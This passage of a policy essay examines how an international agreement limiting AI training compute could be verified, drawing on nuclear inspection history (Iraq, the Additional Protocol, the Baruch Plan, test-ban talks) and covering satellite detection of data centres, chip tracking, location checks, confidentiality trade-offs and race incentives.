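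These figures cover the direct cost of visits but not the cost of developing chips that keep trustworthy records. Baker's comparison is less reassuring about detection than about cost, because nuclear inspectors never had to work out what software a machine had been running, and he acknowledges that arms control offers no obvious precedent for this. Ansari still rates the main methods as needing research, so Baker's first condition remains unmet more than three years later. No international body has begun the limited inspections that would meet the second.

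Delay makes the problem harder. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure recording mechanisms, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years, for a total of at least five and a half years. If the computing needed for a given language model keeps halving every eight months, it will fall about 300-fold in five and a half years, so a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. To catch a run of that size at a site with 100,000 of today's chips, inspectors using Shavit's method would have to examine more than 20,000 chips a year, compared with fewer than 100 for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

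## Finding undeclared computing

Checks on declared data centres rely on governments to list the sites. A government that plans to break an agreement can leave a site off the list, as Iraq did with much of its nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s.

### Iraq in 1991

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre, but the standard agreement normally limited them to agreed "strategic points" inside declared facilities. Some governments had wanted such limits around 1970 because they feared industrial espionage. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, write that Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to those the inspectors visited.

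Other parts of the programme were far from any declared site. According to the Australian foreign ministry's paper *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, ordinary safeguards would probably never have found them. Governments had assumed that few states could afford a separate set of secret plants, and that other states would easily notice one.

Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them access to any person, document or place. The first proof of enrichment came from microscopic uranium particles on the clothes of hostages Iraq had held. Other governments used overhead images to direct inspectors to an army barracks, to which Iraq had moved equipment from an undeclared site. Iraqi officials obstructed the inspection, but on 7 July 1991, after the head of the IAEA flew in, they admitted to converting and enriching uranium.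 Hirsch (2004) writes that the programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected.

Even with these powers, inspectors needed years to get a full account of Iraq's programme. According to *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), Iraq denied until 1995 that its Al Atheer site had been a centre for weapons work. It handed over large quantities of documents on centrifuges and bomb design only when the programme's former head, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left the country and seemed likely to talk. A government would be unlikely to accept such intrusive inspections unless it had just lost a war.

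Inspectors were absent from Iraq between December 1998 and November 2002, and outsiders made the opposite mistake of believing that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, says that satellite images and purchasing records could not settle the question, and that defectors could embellish or invent their stories. About three months after inspectors returned, the IAEA reported no evidence of a revival. Baute was defending his own office's work, but the American-led search after the 2003 invasion found nothing to contradict that report.

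### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA's member states approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) sets out its terms for the US Congress. A state that adopts the protocol has to report much more than its nuclear material, including research on enrichment that uses no uranium, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It also has to describe the use of every building on a nuclear site, which would have covered the secret work at Tuwaitha.

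Inspectors can enter buildings on a nuclear site at two hours' notice during an inspection, and can visit any other location the IAEA specifies at 24 hours' notice. There they can wipe surfaces and send the samples to a laboratory. Before visiting an undeclared location, the IAEA normally has to raise a specific question and give the state a chance to answer.

The negotiators also left gaps in the Protocol. Rosenthal and colleagues note that its lists omit dual-use goods, which have nuclear and ordinary uses, and that states must routinely report exports of nuclear equipment but not imports. The IAEA had proposed reporting and checking both.

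The Protocol is voluntary. By June 2025, it was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA. For 2024, the IAEA examined 137 states with both a Protocol and a full safeguards agreement. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The narrower conclusion doesn't imply wrongdoing, since the IAEA may not have finished its evaluation. But more than 25 years after the Protocol was approved, inspectors still can't rule out undeclared material in many of the countries that have accepted it.

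### Which methods would work for chips

An AI agreement could copy many of the Protocol's rules on reporting and access. Governments could describe every building at a data centre and let inspectors visit other sites at short notice. They could also report new data centres before construction. Until 1992, the rules let a state wait to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant could be almost finished. The IAEA now expects notice as soon as a government decides to build. Such a rule would be even more useful for AI, because a large data centre can take years to build, while a training run may take only weeks.

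Environmental sampling has no counterpart in AI inspections because chips leave no isotopic trace. Inspectors would therefore also need to give less notice. The Protocol's negotiators accepted 24 hours because they thought a state could not remove the evidence of nuclear work in that time, but it might be able to remove the evidence of undeclared computing.

Above all, inspectors need to know where to look. DFAT's paper argues that stronger access rights would do little to make up for not knowing specific locations. It predicts that undeclared centrifuge plants will be very hard to find because they are small, and concludes that the best answer is to limit which states have the technology. So even nuclear inspectors depend partly on control of the equipment.

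### Satellites, electricity records and informants

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a limit on computing into three problems: stopping forbidden work on monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. After comparing eight sets of proposals, they conclude that finding hidden chips becomes unmanageable first as the permitted amount of computing falls. A lower limit means inspectors have to find smaller sites, which are harder to detect, but it doesn't make monitored chips any harder to watch.

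Satellites can pick out large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and gives off nearly all of it as heat. It can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only about 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000-square-metre building stands out.

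The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates with the practical speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s per chip.

| Chips at the site | Power | Visible from above | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusual for the building's size | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling similar to a hospital's or hotel's | 8 years | 29 days |
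| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 79 years | 290 days |

Satellites would work fairly well for checking compliance with a ban on training at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because a site too small for them to recognise would need most of a year or longer to reach that limit. They would work poorly for the strictest draft treaty, which bans training at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Better training methods also make satellite monitoring less effective, because developers can then train the same model at a smaller site.

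The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public test. A program searching satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than public ones.

Electricity records provide separate evidence, because a data centre tends to draw power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and inspectors would need the power company's cooperation to see the records. Comparing the records with satellite images would at least shorten the list of buildings to visit.

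That list grows quickly as the limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). At that pace, an AI inspectorate could visit every large data centre within six months, but would need up to ten years to visit all the smaller ones. It would also have to consider other buildings that use similar amounts of power, and the United States alone has millions of those at the 0.1-megawatt level.

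Employees may know things that satellites cannot show, so several draft agreements would protect whistleblowers. A small site has fewer employees who might come forward. The defectors' stories about Iraq also show the risk of acting on a tip alone. Baute suggests that inspectors in Iraq could easily have settled many of the doubts those stories raised.

### What the untraced chips show

Public records show who owns AI chips much more often than where the chips are. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million leading chips and has traced more than three-quarters of them to their owners, but only about 15 per cent, or roughly 3 million, to particular sites.

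The missing 85 per cent are not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI looked only for sites large and prominent enough to confirm from public sources, such as permits, company documents and satellite images. Microsoft and Amazon know where their chips are, but Epoch AI had no power to make them disclose the locations.

Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company, and this figure is a better guide to how many a cheat might have. But it includes chips attributed to China as a whole and chips that belong to smaller known companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

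A single cluster of a million chips would draw about 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces, and would be very hard to miss. The same chips could also be split among 100 sites with 10,000 chips each, or 1,000 sites with 1,000 each. The total is therefore little help in estimating how many hidden sites there might be, or in telling whether there are any. It could also be too low, because a chip with a known owner may no longer be where the owner says it is.

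Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tried to hide them. Inspectors could not rule out that a determined government had hidden a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal.

### Tracking new chips from the factory

Supporters of an agreement can reply that inspectors would not have to keep searching for new hidden stocks if they tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. A cheat would then have only the undeclared chips that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because few companies make the chips and their main components. If tracking failed, governments could stop production.

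If new chips were tracked, the hidden stock would shrink as a share of the world's computing, but it could still do harm. Chips wear out slowly. In one American fleet of 1,056 advanced chips, operators replaced only about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a hidden stock would lose about 2 per cent in five years. Better training methods would also let its owner do more with the remaining chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that pace, 10,000 hidden chips could after a little over two years train a model that would have needed 100,000 at the start.

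This is a strong reason to start tracking chips before there is an agreement, because each year of untracked production adds more that inspectors may later have to find. The records would have to cover Chinese factories as well as those that supply Nvidia. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's tracking.

### Checking where exported chips are

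American export controls give governments a chance to try out tracking without a treaty. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate how reliably each would catch evasion by state-backed buyers, front companies and smugglers. The ratings are their own judgements, not test results. Six of the ten are:

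| Method | What it involves | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Following a sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low |
| Stricter customer checks | Searching company records for a buyer's hidden owners before the sale | Medium |
| Live video tours | An auditor directing staff around the site with a camera | Medium |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors checking the chips and their serial numbers | High |
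| Random recall | The owner delivering a chosen chip to a US office within 24 to 48 hours | High |
| Reply-time check | A chip answering a signal from a server at a known place | High |

The high rating for on-site inspection depends on inspectors being careful. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. Inspectors were allegedly shown dummy servers as part of the scheme. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment works and, for stronger proof, having a running chip identify itself with its secret cryptographic key.

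The reply-time check uses the same key, so another machine can't answer in the chip's place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the server sent its signal, the chip's distance in kilometres is at most

300 × *t* ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because a round trip would take at least 30 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may be far away or the network congested. The servers must also be trustworthy, because anyone who controlled one could falsify the times.

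Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location checks would cost less than $1 million for the software on the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have tested a basic version on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, which a US House committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require some form of location check on exported advanced chips.

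The check works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it can't track chips during shipping or storage. It also can't find a hidden data centre directly. But it can be combined with a register of every chip, as in nuclear material accountancy, to show how many have stopped responding. Some of these will have failed or be in storage, and inspectors can ask the owners to produce the rest.

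Avellar and Grunewald suggest that experience with export controls could help governments monitor a future AI agreement. But the controls apply only to chips that leave the United States. Under an agreement, China would also want assurance about chips in Virginia or Texas, and it would have little reason to trust location reports from servers that Nvidia runs.

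## How much openness an agreement needs

Every check on computing gives inspectors information about the company or country they are checking, and a rival might be able to use that information. The fifth premise of the nuclear comparison is that inspections expose no more than the parties can accept. Physicists were arguing about secrecy and openness years before anyone built an atomic bomb.

### Bohr and the wartime secrets

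In early 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues abroad to stop publishing research on chain reactions, because German scientists would read it. A team in Paris published anyway, and American journals began withholding papers only in 1940. Grace (2015), whose study Hatz reviews, finds that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best. His campaign probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to. Secrecy could also reveal a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the United States must be working on a bomb.

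The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought secrecy between governments was the greater danger. He learned of the American and British bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) reproduces the memoranda he then wrote for American leaders. In July 1944 he told President Roosevelt that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb. He expected other countries to find cheaper ways to make fissile material and to prepare in secret. He argued that only openness about industry and military preparations could prevent an arms race, and that no government would agree to such openness without a guarantee of common security in return.

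Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was finished, because a later offer could look like coercion. That September, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea. In 1948 Bohr went further and suggested that the United States propose full mutual openness before any treaty on atomic energy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in the New York Review of Books that Bohr knew an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union. Bohr therefore thought it essential to consult Moscow while it was still an ally.

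Nobody tried Bohr's plan, so we can only guess whether it would have worked. The Soviet Union opened parts of its nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel argues that this helped end the nuclear arms race. But it happened four decades after Bohr's proposal, under a reforming leader.

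Bohr could recommend universal access to scientific discoveries because someone who had read all the physics still had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium to build a bomb. He expected that effort to be conspicuous enough for inspectors to control. By contrast, someone who downloads an AI model's weights already has the finished product.

### Four kinds of openness

Bohr wanted to open both the science and the factories to everyone. An AI agreement could treat the two separately, because their audiences need different information.

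| Who gets access | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | An international agency reads a data centre's chip records in confidence | An inspector leaks the records or works for a spy service |
| Rival governments | The United States and China tell each other about large training runs | The rival learns what to attack or how to catch up |
| The public | A developer publishes safety tests and incident reports | Competitors read them too |
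| Anyone who wants the technology | A developer publishes a model's weights | Nobody can take the capability back |

Publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers examine it without the developer's permission, but also gives it to people who want to misuse it. The weights don't show how many chips the developer owns or what it is training next, which is what a rival government most needs to know. A developer can publish its models and still keep secret what a treaty on computing would cover.

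Under confidential inspection, IAEA inspectors see plant designs and material accounts that the public never sees. Governments can trust the findings without spreading the technology, but citizens have to take the agency's word for them.

### When inspections reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often fail to reach arms agreements because inspectors would learn more than whether a state is cheating. States therefore keep building weapons even when an agreement would save both sides money. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, they argue, because a state can always admit enough inspectors to remove the doubt.

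They model two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. Suppose a month of secret work costs *k* and has a probability λ of producing the weapon. If the work does not succeed that month, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the lower value of later payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

S is the benefit of the agreement that a cheat would lose, and G is how much better off it would be with the weapon than under punishment. The left side is the expected loss, which includes λ because the model assumes that a finished weapon becomes known at once.

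If S = 10, G = 60, k = 0.2 and λ = 2 per cent, the watching state needs about an 8 per cent chance of detecting the work each month. If the cheat could work twice as fast, so that λ was 4 per cent, the required chance would rise to about 19 per cent. Neither figure is close to certainty, and Coe and Vaynman stress that inspections never have to be perfect.

This gives a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because inspectors may discover where the host is weak. Above that maximum, the watching state would gain more from attacking, or from building up its own forces, than from keeping the agreement. If inspectors must visit ten military bases to reach the 8 per cent, and the host can safely show them only five, no inspection plan will satisfy both sides. If inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two states could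 always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Whether a workable middle range exists depends partly on how hard the weapon is to see. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the dockyards. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies. A factory for passenger planes could quickly switch to making bombers, so checking compliance would have required intrusive inspections.

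The range also depends on which other secrets the inspectors would come across. Britain opposed inspections in the early 1930s because its military stocks had run dangerously low. A minister feared that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and show France that Britain could not honour its promise of protection.

Large data centres resemble the warships in this comparison, since satellites can find most of them. The work their chips do is more like the output of an aircraft factory. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that governments want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. With AI, the same chips can serve both uses on the same day, in data centres that also hold customers' files and the developer's model weights.

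### Iraq's palaces

Coe and Vaynman's most troubling case is Iraq after 1991. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect himself. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting against him.

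American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake. A government might refuse access to a data centre because it trains forbidden models there, or because its intelligence service uses the building.

Coe and Vaynman say the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure counts the spending in rivalries where the problem arose, and the problem could have caused a far smaller share. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. However, the case studies show officials worrying in private about inspections, which is better evidence than their public excuses.

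### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban show how politicians agree, or fail to agree, on an acceptable level of doubt. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and each visit was also an opportunity to spy.

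Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. If a visit to the right place always revealed a test, three inspections would have a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one of the five, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. Either number of inspections might deter a cautious cheat but would not satisfy someone who wanted proof.

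Each government's number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so compromising on five might not have been enough. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks, and both countries went on testing underground for decades.

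### A US–China agreement on training runs

Daley applies these lessons to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run that would use more than a set amount of computing on the covered chips, and undeclared runs above that amount would be illegal. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and other operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A secretariat run by both countries would receive a narrow set of those records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for a visit if something looked wrong. The parties would decide beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

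The agreement would provide warning but would not cap model capabilities. Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible if both countries expect to keep developing AI and neither believes a small lead will last. A country that expected a lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

His main claim is that in AI, solving one verification problem can make another worse. Giving inspectors more assurance exposes more of the host's secrets, and protecting those secrets leaves more doubt, which politicians who oppose the agreement can use to demand still more access. Better AI tools help inspectors recognise a forbidden run, but also help them infer things the host never agreed to reveal.

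For example, the secretariat might start with monthly electricity totals for each data centre. These reveal little, but American senators could object that a forbidden training run might be hidden in them. Minute-by-minute records would be more convincing, but they might also let a skilled analyst work out when a run had crashed and how efficiently the developer used its chips. China would want those details obscured, and the senators would object again.

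Daley describes how this spiral could happen but does not measure how strong it would be. Better technology can ease the trade-off, as it did for missiles in the 1980s.

### Ways to check without seeing everything

In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States then proposed intrusive inspections at a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Both governments accepted this arrangement, even though the Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations.

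An AI version would report only whether a cluster had exceeded the permitted amount of computing. The treaty would have to fix the threshold, because inspectors who could change it each time could use 20 yes-or-no answers to pick out one value from about a million (2<sup>20</sup>). Both sides would also have to trust the instrument, since the host would worry about a hidden transmitter and the inspectors about a rigged result.

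Under managed access, the host arranges an inspection so that inspectors can check compliance with a treaty without seeing unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to cover equipment, put away papers, log off computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random. This would work well for counting chips, because inspectors can read serial numbers while the computers are logged off. It would be much less useful for finding out what the chips have computed, because the evidence is on those computers.

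Governments can also make confidential declarations that only inspectors see. Nearly all states already tell the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, so Baker expects they could accept doing the same for data centres. A reluctant government could first hand over a separate hash of each entry on its list of sites, calculated with a secret random number so that nobody could guess the address. Inspectors would pick some of the hashes, and the government would reveal only those entries. The hashes would prevent it from changing the other entries later, but not from leaving a site off the list in the first place.

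A neutral inspectorate could in principle remove the trade-off by telling each side only whether the other had complied. Coe and Vaynman doubt that this would be easy in practice. Each government has to believe that the inspectors would report a rival's cheating and that the rival has no spies among them. Iraq had good reason to suspect that there were spies among the inspectors sent there.

Cryptography could reduce the need to trust people. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system called FlashProve. The developer issues a short code that commits it to one set of model weights. Each answer can then come with a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof, and the weights stay secret. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI.

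The main drawback is the extra computing the proofs need. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. A developer could avoid most of this by recording every answer and proving only one in 1,000, chosen by the inspectors afterwards, which would add roughly 7 to 10 per cent to its computing. But proving a whole training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take nearly 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP at the same overhead. The proofs also cover only the answers a developer submits, so they could not reveal another model running on undeclared chips.

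For now, the fifth premise probably holds for chips at large commercial sites, where a careful inspector can count them and learn little else. It does not hold for checking what developers train, because the methods that protect secrets are unfinished or expensive.

### Sharing safety methods with a rival

Rivals may also want to make each other's technology safer, which can require a different kind of openness. According to Hatz, Ding (2024) compared cases in which the United States did and did not help the Soviet Union (later Russia) and China with nuclear safety and security. He found that the complexity of the technology and the level of trust mattered most. Complex technologies required close technical cooperation, in which each side risked exposing sensitive information.

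One of the AI proposals Ding considers is named after permissive action links, the coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A government can recommend these locks to a rival in a sentence, but helping to fit one means discussing how the weapon works.

AI safety methods also vary in how much openness they need. An American company could advise a Chinese one to check that its test computers are cut off from the internet without losing anything. Helping the Chinese company build a monitor for its own agents might require engineers from both to study how the model reasons and where it fails. The simplest methods are therefore the best place to start. Governments could share incident reports long before they trusted each other enough for joint engineering, though the reports might still reveal what a company had been testing.

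### The redacted evidence on Anthropic

Companies face a similar trade-off when they let in an evaluator. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR interviewed staff and saw data on training methods and computing, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

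According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public could not see it. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. METR noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

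A second comparison comes from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), which describes public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The versions do not contradict each other, but the private one sounds much less certain, and people who read only the public one can miss that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. METR also thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

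Redactions had mattered less before. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to an earlier report on sabotage risk were justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from what it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The change may have more to do with the subject than with growing secrecy. Competitors can use evidence of what makes research faster to catch up, but evidence that a model might sabotage its developer, though embarrassing, is of limited use to them.

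That complicates any agreement on the pace of AI, because the facts that would show compliance are the ones developers most want to hide. Giving those facts to an official inspectorate would help. Mowshowitz, for instance, wants Congress to subpoena the full report. An agency with legal powers could insist on access, whereas METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation. But Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe a conclusion without being able to read the evidence for it.

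### Auditors of personal data

Inspections of personal data often put the people described in the data at risk, rather than the company or the government. An auditor checking whether a hospital keeps more data than it needs may have to look at patients' files. If the auditor takes copies away, there are two sets of files to protect. An inspectorate that collected samples from hospitals, banks and phone companies could end up with a more revealing database than any of them has.

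Even rules that let people see their own data can cause leaks. In 2019 the Oxford researcher James Pavur used the GDPR to request his fiancée's data from companies, with her consent. Some sent him her records without properly checking who was asking.

Auditors can avoid much of the danger by leaving the records where they are. The company runs an agreed program on its own computers, and the auditor receives only totals, such as the number of people in the database or the number of records past their deletion date. Totals can still expose someone. If an auditor is told that 412 people in a database have an illness, and that 411 do when one named patient is left out, the auditor can tell that the patient has it.

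A technique called differential privacy prevents this by adding a random error to each total. With a typical error of about ten people, the two counts might come out as 405 and 418, which would reveal almost nothing about any one patient. The same error makes no practical difference to an auditor checking whether a company holds 2 million people's records or 3 million. Each further question weakens the protection, because someone who asks the same thing many times can average the errors away. The rules therefore also have to limit the number of questions.

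The company could also cheat by running the program on a cleaned copy of the database. To rule that out, the auditor would need to see how the company's systems fit together and probably compare some real records with the totals. A small sample, read on the premises by someone with a legal duty of confidence, exposes far fewer people than a full copy. For a register of people's religion or politics, the risk would still outweigh the benefit, because even one dishonest auditor could do serious harm.

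## How competition undermines restraint

The sixth premise of the nuclear comparison is that competitors prefer mutual restraint to racing. If they would rather race, even inspections that expose no secrets would achieve little. The United States and the Soviet Union first faced this choice in 1946, when only the Americans had the bomb, and they chose to race.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Its consultants, led by Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone would not be enough (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every activity with a military use, from mining to the production of fissile material.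 Any enrichment plant run by a country would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

Countries could still have had their own power stations, using material the authority had treated so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Such treatment is impossible, though scientists then thought it would work. The authority would have spread its own plants among several countries, so that no single country could seize them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would have handed over its bombs and factories in stages and would not have stopped making bombs before the authority existed.

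President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present American policy to the UN. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN's atomic energy commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch had made the plan harsher. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report relied on openness and cooperation, whereas Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. He also left mining to private companies and wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

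Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, saw the problem with that order. He said the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the United States did not know about its research and its uranium. Baruch was asking it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had such weapons, it would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

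In December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the negotiations. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. But two government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Stalin did not seem to fear an arms race and opposed letting foreign inspectors in. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

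A US–China agreement on AI could easily repeat Baruch's mistake, for example by starting with an inventory of Chinese chips while American companies kept training models. If both countries exchanged inventories on the same day, neither would have to disclose first. They would still have to agree on what to do about the American lead.

### Mutual vulnerability

In work for the think tank RAND that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) contrast the Baruch Plan with the NPT of 1968. They argue that the NPT became possible because the superpowers could by then destroy each other, and both gained from keeping others from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI without first sharing an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

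The NPT is an imperfect precedent for an agreement between the leading AI powers, because it let the superpowers keep their arsenals and mostly restrained everyone else. The treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles are a closer precedent. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the United States first tried to preserve its lead, but had lost much of it by the early 1960s. Both countries kept adding warheads and missile defences until the competition itself became a source of instability, and then they negotiated. Mutual vulnerability did not make the treaties permanent. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

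Governments may also find limits on AI harder to accept than limits on nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack. A government with 1,000 warheads that would survive a first strike gains little from another 1,000, so it loses little by giving up the extra ones. Nobody has found a point where the strategic value of AI levels off, and a government that expects each better model to bring a further advantage has more to lose by stopping.

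### Two kinds of race

Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to race for more powerful AI or hold back. The table shows how country A values each outcome on an arbitrary scale. In the right-hand column, any race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a disaster worth −16 to each country, whoever causes it.

| Outcome | Value to A if racing is safe | Value to A with a 10% chance of disaster |
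|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.2 |
| Only the rival races | 1 | −0.7 |

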